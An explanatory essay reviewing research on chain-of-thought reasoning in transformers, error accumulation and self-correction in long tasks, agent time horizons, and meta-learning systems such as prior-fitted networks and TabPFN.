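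Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that when a transformer writes a token and reads it back, the last layer's result becomes an input to the first layer, and all the layers are available again. They prove that a transformer that writes T tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates. For each token, attention looks up the two values that the next gate needs, and the rest of the layer computes the gate's output. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that two layers are enough for this simulation.

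Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine long sequences of rearrangements of five items. Without a chain of thought, the models were correct about 20% of the time, no better than guessing. Only models that could read their own intermediate answers back solved the task well. Models that received all the intermediate results as training targets but couldn't read their own answers back did worse. The advantage therefore came at least partly from the extra steps, not just from more informative training. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that fits this explanation, in which a model that wrote a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly.

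Current language models also write more as the sequence gets longer. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gave ten models descriptions of five people swapping rooms. Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically wrote 3,092 tokens of reasoning for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 tokens per swap at every length. It got every room right in all five 1,000-swap documents.

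### How much a longer chain adds

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proved that transformers of constant size can solve arithmetic problems and equations by writing out derivations in ordinary notation. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that the problems a transformer can solve with a chain of thought depend on how fast the chain grows with the length of the input, n.

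| Length of the chain | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Little or nothing more |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and possibly more |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

Logarithmic chains add so little because few different chains are possible. A model that chooses between two tokens at each of ten steps can write only 1,024 different chains, and a parallel circuit can check them all at once. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that models using such chains can solve only problems that need very little memory, and Li and colleagues tightened the limit to TC⁰ under slightly different assumptions.

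A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states and moves from one to another as it reads each symbol. The five cups form such a machine, with 120 states. A linear chain is enough to simulate it because the model can write the new state after every symbol.

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Merrill and Sabharwal's result about P follows from limits on both sides:

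TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

TIME(t) means the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) means those a transformer can solve by writing about t tokens. The limit on the right ignores some logarithmic factors. If t is n³, the transformer can solve every problem that takes n³ steps and none that takes much more than n⁶. Both are fixed powers of n, so the problems that transformers can solve when the number of tokens may be any fixed power of n are exactly those in P. P includes solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the route problem as one that transformers probably can't solve without a chain of thought. P probably doesn't include planning in general, which is PSPACE-complete.

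The proof that transformers can do this much uses an idealized form of attention and a small change to how the layers rescale their inputs. Li and colleagues' version also allows a different transformer for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal add that very long chains would probably require too much computation on a large model.

### A place for reasoning to run

A transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the length of its chain of thought. The chain gives the model somewhere to carry out a procedure, but the model still needs to have the procedure. Similarly, the processor in a laptop can run any program, but a new one with an empty memory can't reason about anything. Inferring from the simulation result that chain of thought is the core of reasoning therefore has the same weakness as the earlier argument from Turing-completeness.

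The theorems show that some setting of a transformer's parameters would run the right procedure. They don't show that training will find it. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, studied whether a transformer trained on short chains would continue to work on longer ones. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, but a transformer can't erase what it has written, so to find the current symbol it has to:

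1. add up all the machine's past movements to work out where it is on the tape
2. find the last time it was there
3. read what it wrote at that time

Transformers have difficulty learning lookups like these in a way that extends to longer texts. Kraus and colleagues prove that the methods that reliably extend to longer problems can solve only problems in TC⁰. Their proof assumes a fixed vocabulary, the usual ways of marking word positions, and an idealized model of training. Under these assumptions, chain of thought adds none of the power described in the earlier theorems if the methods must also work reliably on longer problems.

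They also found a way around this. If every position on the tape has its own label, and the model records each change as "old value, new value," then a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine at any length. But the supply of labels must grow with the problem. In a test with rearrangements of five items, they trained small transformers on lengths of up to 30. Models with labels worked up to about 1.7 times that length, and models that also recorded the changes did better still. The lines in Lee's room-swap documents were numbered, which may have helped the language models in the same way.

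In another experiment, Lee gave the model Qwen3.8-27B two rearrangements of five items and asked for the result of doing both. Without visible reasoning, it was right 3 times out of 100 and usually just copied the second rearrangement. When it wrote out its steps, it was right 96 times out of 100. A shortage of layers is unlikely to explain the failures, because combining two rearrangements takes very few dependent steps. The model had probably learned from text a procedure for solving such problems in writing, but had never learned to solve them in a single pass.

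Lee, who works at the company Attractor Dynamics, was mainly testing a way to move the procedure outside the model. The model only lists the swaps, and a small program applies them using a 120-by-120 table. With the program, all seven models that Lee tested both ways solved all five of the longest documents, including four models that had solved none of them alone. Those four could read every swap but couldn't keep track of the combined result. The procedure they lacked can be written as a very short program, and a conventional program that also read the swaps itself took less than a millisecond per document.

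*CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint* (2025) argues that a chain of thought works by constraining the model to imitate patterns of reasoning from its training data. This is partly compatible with the computational account, since a model that correctly imitates the cup table for a thousand lines has also tracked the cups. The two accounts differ more over unfamiliar problems, where the model may have no suitable pattern to imitate.

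### Where it helps

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 language models on 20 sets of questions. Chain of thought helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. On MMLU, a broad exam, it made almost no difference unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign, which usually indicates a calculation. We would expect this if chain of thought helps mainly by adding serial steps, because recalling a fact takes few of them.

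The models in that study mostly wrote out their reasoning because a prompt told them to. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of thought, and the gains now extend at least to unfamiliar games. In the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, Astra did much better with maximum reasoning effort than with none, although low effort was worse than none. The benefit probably depends less on a problem's subject than on how many steps it has that build on earlier ones. A difficult chemistry question can need as many of these steps as an algebra question, while a question about a date needs hardly any, for both the earlier and the newer models.

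### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks, or 1,023 with ten. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure made little difference. The researchers concluded that the models had basic limits in carrying out exact procedures.

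Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the larger Hanoi puzzles required more text than the models could output, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution. When he asked models for a short program that would print the Hanoi moves, they could write one. This shows that they could describe the procedure, but the Apple researchers were testing whether they could carry it out. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated part of the study in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They agreed that some of the river crossings were impossible, and found that models easily solved very large solvable ones. But models still failed at the Tower of Hanoi with around eight disks, even when they were allowed to produce the moves a few at a time.

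Lee's results from 2026 include failures of both kinds. On one set of 30 long problems, where variables repeatedly change value, Claude Opus 5.5 solved all 17 that it finished and ran out of space on the other 13. On another set, where variables swap values, GPT-6 Sol solved none of 30 but ran out of space on only four. It solved one when given four times the space and a higher effort setting.

The number of steps that models can follow has also increased. Following 1,000 room swaps takes about as many steps as solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, though the swaps are given, while a Hanoi player has to work out the moves. Three of the ten models solved all five documents of that length, two solved four, one solved one and four solved none. Five documents is a small sample, and one was easy to get right by accident because everyone ended up back where they started. Still, if some reasoning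 models can now get through a thousand steps, collapse at a fixed number of steps can't be a general property of these models. Errors still accumulate, since one misread swap can make every later line wrong.

### Steps that can be removed

Many chains are longer than they need to be. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, took finished chains from four models on six sets of questions. They removed one step at a time, keeping each deletion only if the model still gave its original answer, until they could remove nothing more. On average, 46% of the steps could go, and the shortened chain led to the original answer in 86% of cases. (The method should in principle preserve every answer, so the 86% is a little puzzling.)

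Removing half the steps at random preserved only 47% of answers, while removing the same share with the researchers' own method preserved 79%, so the steps their method kept were not arbitrary. On easy problems, 58% of the steps were removable, compared with 34% on hard ones. Chains for graduate-level science questions were about as hard to shorten as those for competition mathematics, which supports the idea that the number of dependent steps matters more than the subject.

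Chowdhury and Manocha's method measures which steps support the answer once the whole chain exists, where "the answer" means whatever the model originally said, right or wrong. They say that the method doesn't reveal a model's internal computation, so it doesn't show that models could have skipped nearly half of their reasoning. In the cup example, someone could read the right answer off the last line alone, but the model needed the other lines to get there.

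### Reasoning in hidden states

A network can also take the extra steps without writing text, by applying the same layers repeatedly and passing its activations from one round to the next, as the Tiny Recursive Model does. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that such looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds. When the number of rounds is only logarithmic, they can do strictly more, because each round updates every position in parallel while a chain adds only one token. For 1,000 swaps of the cups, a looped network could in principle combine the swaps in pairs and finish in about ten rounds, whereas the written method needs a thousand lines. However, nobody can read the loop's intermediate results, and the main difficulty remains that training has to find a procedure for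 the loop to run.

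## Self-monitoring and error correction

Errors accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes 100 steps without an error in 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it catches and repairs nine errors in ten, one step in a thousand stays wrong, and it succeeds in 90% of attempts.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a general formula. If each step is right with probability p, the number of steps a system can complete with an overall success rate of s is

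H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% success rate, H is 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999. Correcting nine errors in ten therefore lets a system handle tasks ten times as long, even if it makes errors just as often. The formula applies to both proofs and tax returns, which makes error correction an attractive candidate for part of a general reasoning core. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step.

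### Time horizons and the rate of failure

METR, a research organization, applies a similar idea to AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it can complete with a given probability. For example, an agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take people an hour.

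Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Survival analysts call this a constant hazard rate. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = (1/2)^(t / T₅₀)

If an AI agent fails at a constant rate throughout a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should then be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Across a range of models, however, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80% horizons four to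 six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate implies about three times.

Ord took the constant failure rate as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would give them about 6% at twelve hours, but they were still above 20%, perhaps because they were repairing subtasks that had gone wrong. Ord also pointed out that differences in ability within the group could produce the same pattern.

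In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t / λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls during a task if k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human one, because its 50% horizon was very long and its 80% horizon only average. He was puzzled when its k turned out to be similar to that of other models.

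Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a falling failure rate can't support the conclusion that agents correct more of their errors as they go, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for each hour of a hard one. It succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The second hour looks much safer than the first only because nearly all the successes at two hours come from easy tasks.

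Running each task twice helps separate the two explanations. In this example, the agent succeeds in both runs of a one-hour task 41% of the time, the same as its success rate on a single run of a two-hour task. The two figures always match if the failure rate within each task is constant. If the failure rate falls as a task goes on, the chance of succeeding in both one-hour runs will match the chance of succeeding in a single run of some task longer than two hours.

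When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. In the older of two data releases, the five strongest models showed signs of a rising rate. In the newer release, no leading model did when the analysis included only tasks on which METR had timed people. The test assumes that separate runs are independent and that the start of a long task is like a short task. Zhao is the only author, and AI assistants carried out much of the derivation. Success rates are therefore weak evidence of whether agents recover from mistakes, and individual errors provide better evidence.

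### Four parts of correcting an error

Correcting an error involves detecting it, locating it, deciding whether to continue, and repairing it. For example, a chemist might mistakenly calculate that a reaction produced 130 grams of a substance when the ingredients could have made at most 100.

| Part | What could work in any subject | What takes knowledge of chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice that 130 is more than the maximum of 100 | Suspect a result of 98, because this reaction usually gives about 60 |
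| Locate | Recheck the calculation line by line | Know that a damp product weighs too much |
| Decide | Compare the cost of stopping with the cost of being wrong | Know whether the next reaction needs an exact amount |
| Repair | Return to the last reliable step and redo it | Dry the product and weigh it again |

The procedures in the middle column could be short programs, and they are plausible parts of a core. But looking for contradictions reveals an error only if the error conflicts with information the reasoner already has. A result of 98 grams, for example, doesn't conflict with anything on the page. Redoing a step also fails when the mistake comes from a false belief, because the belief will cause the same mistake again.

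Deciding matters more than it may seem, because a checker can raise false alarms. Take the system that gets 99% of its steps right, and suppose its checker repairs nine errors in ten but also spoils one correct step in a hundred. The share of wrong steps is then

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0109

This error rate is slightly worse than the original 0.01, so the chance of completing 100 steps falls from 37% to 33%. When most steps are right, even a good detector does harm unless it very rarely flags correct steps as errors.

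### Rechecking without feedback

Early language models had this problem. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again. In one condition, the models received no outside information. In the other, the researchers checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the process as soon as the model was right.

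| Model and test | First answer | After two unaided reviews | With correct answers used to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Llama 2, an open model, dropped from 62.0% to 36.5% accuracy on the mathematics questions after reviewing its answers. On the same questions, GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer, but when it switched, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues tried several ways of asking the models to review their answers, and none raised accuracy.

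The last column separates detecting errors from repairing them. The models could often produce a right answer once an external check had established that the first was wrong, so their main weakness was judging their own work. However, the common-sense test exaggerates their skill at repair because it is multiple choice, and a model that knows its first answer is wrong has fewer options left to guess from.

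Huang and colleagues also compared debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 with voting, in which the model answered the same question independently several times and a program chose the most common result. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. Voting is a short procedure that needs no understanding of the subject and never identifies which step went wrong. It works when wrong answers differ from one another and right answers agree, so it can't remove a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

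### What reinforcement learning changed

These results are from 2023. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, later demonstrated that a fairly simple form of reinforcement learning could produce models that explore alternatives as they write. But the same training helps some models much more than others. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for the reason in four behaviors:

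- Verification: checking an intermediate result.
- Backtracking: giving up an approach that isn't working and trying another.
- Subgoal setting: dividing a problem into steps.
- Backward chaining: working back from the desired result.

The last two are close to the methods of the General Problem Solver and MYCIN. The first two are forms of error correction.

The researchers trained two open models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the number puzzle Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but after the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen had used all four behaviors much more often from the start, so reinforcement learning could strengthen them.

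To test whether the behaviors caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a small set of worked puzzles before reinforcement learning. Llama caught up with Qwen when the examples contained backtracking and other useful behaviors. Extra room to write was not enough, since Llama still scored only 30–35% when trained on filler text of the same length.

Most surprisingly, Llama improved just as much when every example ended in a wrong answer, as long as the examples showed the right behaviors. Since these examples contained no correct solutions, the model apparently learned a way of working from them, which later training could improve by rewarding attempts that reached the target.

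This is good evidence that a habit of checking can be separated from knowledge of the answers, but checking is unusually easy in Countdown. A player needs only arithmetic to see that an attempt gives 97 when the target is 99, whereas someone assessing a historical argument has no such target. The examples were also Countdown puzzles, so this experiment doesn't show that the habit transfers to other tasks.

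Another experiment comes a little closer to testing transfer. Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that contained the four behaviors and had another model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers. After further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this material and the usual reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama again matched Qwen. Similar pages without the behaviors helped much less. The behaviors therefore carried over from general mathematics to a number puzzle, but the two are closely related.

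When Llama had learned all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two. Gandhi and colleagues expect the most useful behaviors to depend on the task, and they leave open which ones would matter in programming or creative writing. A reasoning core would therefore need a way to choose behaviors that suit the task.

### Backtracking directions in base models

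Reinforcement learning might create the mechanism for backtracking, or it might teach a model to use one that pretraining already produced. Interpretability researchers have tested this with steering, which means adding a chosen pattern of numbers, called a direction, to a model's activations as it writes. Earlier work by Constantin Venhoff and colleagues showed that such directions can control how often a reasoning model backtracks.

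Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of one of these directions. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it that had learned to reason through fine-tuning. Their method had four steps:

1. Collect 300 pieces of reasoning from the fine-tuned model, and have GPT-4o mark where it backtracked.
2. Run the same text through the base model, and average its activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each of those places.
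3. Subtract the average activations for the text in general. The difference is the direction.
4. Add this direction to each model's activations while it writes.

The fine-tuned model then wrote words such as "wait" and "hmm" far more often. The base model did not, even though the direction came from its own activations. A direction calculated from the fine-tuned model was quite similar (0.74 on a scale where 1 means identical) and had about the same effects. The direction did not simply raise the probability of the word "wait," so it seems to represent something more abstract that precedes a change of approach.

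Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing representation. Like the earlier QwQ-32B results, this suggests that pretraining had already produced some of what reasoning training brings out, which may be why a small training update is sometimes enough.

The representation's purpose is less clear. It was active in much of the text, including places where no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was inactive. Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals that work together. They studied only one pair of models, and they measured the effect of steering by counting words such as "wait", which a model can write more often without catching more errors.

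Some evidence that models backtrack for good reasons comes from models that reason in their activations rather than in text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which multiple-choice answer such a model favored at each step. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer for several steps, then switched to another. Accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the rest, though the questions may also have differed in other ways.

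In 72% of the reversals, the model abandoned the wrong answer that most resembled the question in meaning, compared with 25% expected by chance. Most reversals were therefore justified, but only 52% ended on the correct answer. The model seems to have been better at rejecting a superficially attractive answer than at finding the right one, which is the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found.

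### Errors that lead to more errors

The arithmetic at the start of this section treated each step as independent. Sinha and colleagues tested that assumption with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. A model receives a list of words with a number for each. On every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

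Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when answering without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues think that models often fail on long versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi in the same way, by making a mistake in carrying out a plan they know.

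To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The largest models were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history had no errors, but did worse on that turn as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A language model learns in pretraining to continue a text in the way the text has been going, and a text full of mistakes tends to continue with more of them. Making the models larger did not solve the problem, and asking them to check their own answers solved it only partly.

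Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning never referred back to the earlier answers, so they may have been working out each turn afresh rather than noticing and correcting errors. Removing the earlier answers also helped models without this training. A reasoner can therefore avoid some errors by controlling what it reads. This simple procedure works in any subject, as long as the reasoner doesn't need the deleted material.

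*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-8B processed a list of 400 records one at a time, with its written reasoning switched off. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, add two numbers, and report whether the record's code had appeared before. The count was never wrong in 20 runs, but errors in recognizing repeated codes became about six times as frequent after step 200, partly because only the later records repeated codes from far back in the list.

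Shortly after step 100, Serval replaced the number in one of the model's own earlier answers with a number ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false number and never corrected it. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the right number within two steps, again in all 20 runs.

Detecting this error required no specialized knowledge, since a count that jumps from 100 to 111 contradicts the lines above it, and the repair took one addition. A general procedure should catch errors of this kind. Qwen3-8B is a small model, and it might have caught the error with written reasoning switched on. With it off, the model could use a correct count as soon as it received one, but it did nothing about the contradiction in its own record.

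## Learning how to learn

Training can produce planning, abstraction and checking, so the most general part of a core might be whatever lets a system pick up new skills quickly. Meta-learning, which trains a system for this, has two loops:

- The outer loop runs across many tasks. It slowly adjusts the system so that it gets better at learning each one.
- The inner loop runs within a single task. The system sees some examples or tries some actions, and improves at that task.

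Lake and Baroni's network, for example, trained on many grammars in the outer loop and worked out a single new one in the inner loop.

### Prior-fitted networks

What does a network learn from this kind of training? Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, gave a precise answer for one version of it. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible explanation before any data arrive. It then shifts probability towards the explanations that fit the data. Exact calculations are usually too slow, but a prior-fitted network learns to approximate them. Each training step works like this:

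1. Draw a task at random from the prior.
2. Use the task to generate a dataset D and one extra point, with input x and answer y.
3. Give the network D and x, but not y.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to raise the probability it gives to y.

Over many steps, this minimizes the average of

loss = −log q(y | x, D)

where q is the probability that the network gives to the hidden answer.

Suppose a mint makes three kinds of coin in equal numbers, which land heads 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. The network sees two tosses of a coin and has to predict the third. With 3,000 coins, the average results would be:

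| Chance of heads | Coins | First two tosses are heads | All three tosses are heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 40 | 8 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 250 | 125 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 640 | 512 |
| Total | 3,000 | 930 | 645 |

After two heads, the third toss is heads in 645 of 930 cases, or 69%. The network's average loss in these cases is 0.616 if it predicts 69%, compared with 0.693 for 50% and 0.779 for 90%. Training therefore pushes it towards 69%, even though nobody tells it that there are three kinds of coin. Someone who knows how the mint works would get the same answer from Bayes' theorem.

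The same reasoning applies to any prior. For a given D and x, the average loss is

H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the correct Bayesian prediction. H(p) is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor, so the network can't reduce it. KL(p ‖ q) measures how far the network's prediction is from p, and is zero only when the two are equal. The network with the lowest possible loss therefore makes exactly the Bayesian prediction.

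The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find this network, but training seems to get close. Where Müller and colleagues could calculate the exact answer, the trained network's predictions were almost identical to it. *Universal priors* (2026) reports similarly close agreement for a transformer on a different statistical problem.

The guarantee holds only for coins drawn from the prior, the mix of coins the network trained on. Suppose the network has trained on longer runs of tosses from this mint, and someone gives it a trick coin that lands heads 99% of the time. After 20 heads in a row, the ideal network predicts another head with a probability of just under 80%, because no coin in its training had a higher chance of heads than 80%. If the mint had made coins of every possible bias equally often, the ideal prediction would be 21/22, or about 95%. A wider prior improves predictions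 for unusual coins but makes them somewhat less accurate for common ones, and the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a prior that is best for every task.

### From memorizing to learning

A network trained on a limited number of tasks could also just memorize them. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) studied when a network does something more general instead. They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the pixels in its own random way and shuffled the ten labels, so every 3 in a task might be labeled 7. A transformer read a series of scrambled images with their labels, then predicted the label of the next image.

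The researchers counted a network as learning if its predictions improved as it read more examples. They found three phases as the number of training tasks grew:

| Phase | Do examples help on training tasks? | Do examples help on new tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | No, the network already knows the answers | No |
| Recognizing known tasks | Yes | No |
| General learning | Yes | Yes |

General learning required at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network. A simpler network that received only one image at a time never learned this way, and the number of tasks it could handle grew only in proportion to its size.

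Kirsch and colleagues then gave the transformer, trained only on scrambled digits, 99 examples from other collections of images. They compared it with a standard method that updates a network's parameters after every example. Random guessing would score about 10%.

| Images | Transformer | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Clothes | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters | 53.4% | 37.9% |
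| Color photographs | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| House numbers | 14.6% | 10.2% |

A network that can learn to classify clothes after training only on digits has learned something fairly general. But it barely beat guessing on photographs, because 99 examples are too few for a network that hasn't trained on them before. When another network trained on photographs processed the images first, the score rose to about 45%. The general procedure was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from structure specific to photographs.

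The amount of memory a network had while reading the examples predicted its learning ability better than its parameter count did. This makes sense, because everything the network learns about a new task has to fit in that memory.

Training could also stall for tens of thousands of steps before the general procedure appeared. The researchers removed the delay by keeping the labels in one fixed order for part of the training data, which gave the network something easy to memorize first. They suspect that ordinary language contains similar easy material.

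### How many tasks are enough

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, looked for the point at which memorizing gives way to learning. Each of their tasks was a hidden rule

y = w · x + noise

where w is a list of eight numbers that the network has to infer from up to 16 examples. They trained transformers on a fixed set of rules and compared them with two ideal predictors. One assumes that the hidden rule is in the training set, like someone who knows that the mint makes three kinds of coin. The other, called ridge regression, allows for any rule, like someone who expects coins of every bias.

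With up to about 64 rules, the network behaved like the predictor based on the training set. It did very well on those rules and badly on new ones. With more rules, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. Further training on the same rules made the network more specialized below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, and more general above it.

This is surprising because the training objective rewards specialization. Müller and colleagues' proof implies that a predictor specialized to the training set has the lowest loss, however large the set is. Above the threshold, the network's loss was slightly higher than this minimum, and it did much better on new rules as a result. Something in the training process evidently favored the general method.

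Limited capacity may be part of the explanation. A smaller network crossed the threshold at between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, and making it deeper or wider raised that threshold. Penalizing large parameters lowered the threshold in the larger network. These results give some support to Wentworth's claim that training favors compact solutions, measured in parameters, since a network with less room to store separate rules switched to a general method at a lower number of rules.

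The threshold also grew slowly, from roughly 16,000 rules for lists of eight numbers to 33,000 for sixteen and 65,000 for thirty-two, although the space of possible rules grows exponentially. If language behaves similarly, a model might need to see only a tiny fraction of possible tasks to learn in a general way. But every "new" task here used the same formula with different numbers. Raventós and colleagues also note that it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks, so nobody yet knows whether a language model's training is above or below such a threshold.

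### TabPFN

The most successful practical use of this idea so far is TabPFN, a prior-fitted network for tables. Tables are a good test of domain independence because the same column of numbers could record blood pressure in one dataset and the melting points of metals in another. The standard approach is to train a new model for every table. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, instead trained one network on around 100 million artificial tables, none of which contained real data. A program created each table in four steps:

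1. Draw a random diagram of causes and effects.
2. Give each arrow in the diagram a random function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree.
3. Feed random noise in at the top and let it pass through the diagram, once for each row.
4. Choose some points in the diagram as the table's columns, and one as the answer to predict.

The program also added complications such as missing values. Training took two weeks on eight graphics processors. The trained network could then read a real table, including the rows with known answers, and fill in the missing answers in a single pass without changing its parameters.

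Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows. On a scale where the best method on each classification dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0, TabPFN averaged 0.939. CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees, averaged 0.752 without tuning and 0.822 with it. TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds per classification dataset and beat methods that had four hours for tuning. It also matched CatBoost's untuned accuracy with half as many examples. CatBoost did better on some datasets, and the researchers recommended other methods for larger datasets.

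In *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs reports that the latest version of its model handles a million rows and ranks first among 89 methods on a standard benchmark. The model also competes well on time series, which need only some extra software around the network. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applied the model to explosives and similar substances without further training.

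TabPFN works best on tables from a single source. On another benchmark, conventional neural networks tuned to each dataset still outperformed it when the test rows came from a new group, such as another hospital, or from a later period. Prior Labs found that the gap closed when they excluded tables with over 100,000 rows. Results in medicine are mixed too. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares the previous version, TabPFN-3, with XGBoost, another method based on decision trees. TabPFN-3 scored higher on diabetes data (0.842 to 0.828) but lower on two large sets of hospital records (0.792 to 0.819 and 0.759 to 0.792).

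Part of the latest improvement came from Prior Labs adjusting the program to produce more artificial tables with many columns, many categories or grouped rows, which earlier versions handled poorly. TabPFN can learn from tables in any field, but people have to keep extending the range of tables it trains on. Lake and Baroni's network had the same limitation with longer sequences.

### Agents and learned rules

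*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which extends meta-learning from prediction to action. The agent trained by reinforcement learning on an enormous variety of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, while a separate procedure kept selecting tasks just within its abilities. When it met a task it hadn't trained on, it explored, tested guesses about how things worked and usually improved within minutes, about as quickly as people did. Its parameters stayed fixed, so all the learning took place in its memory.

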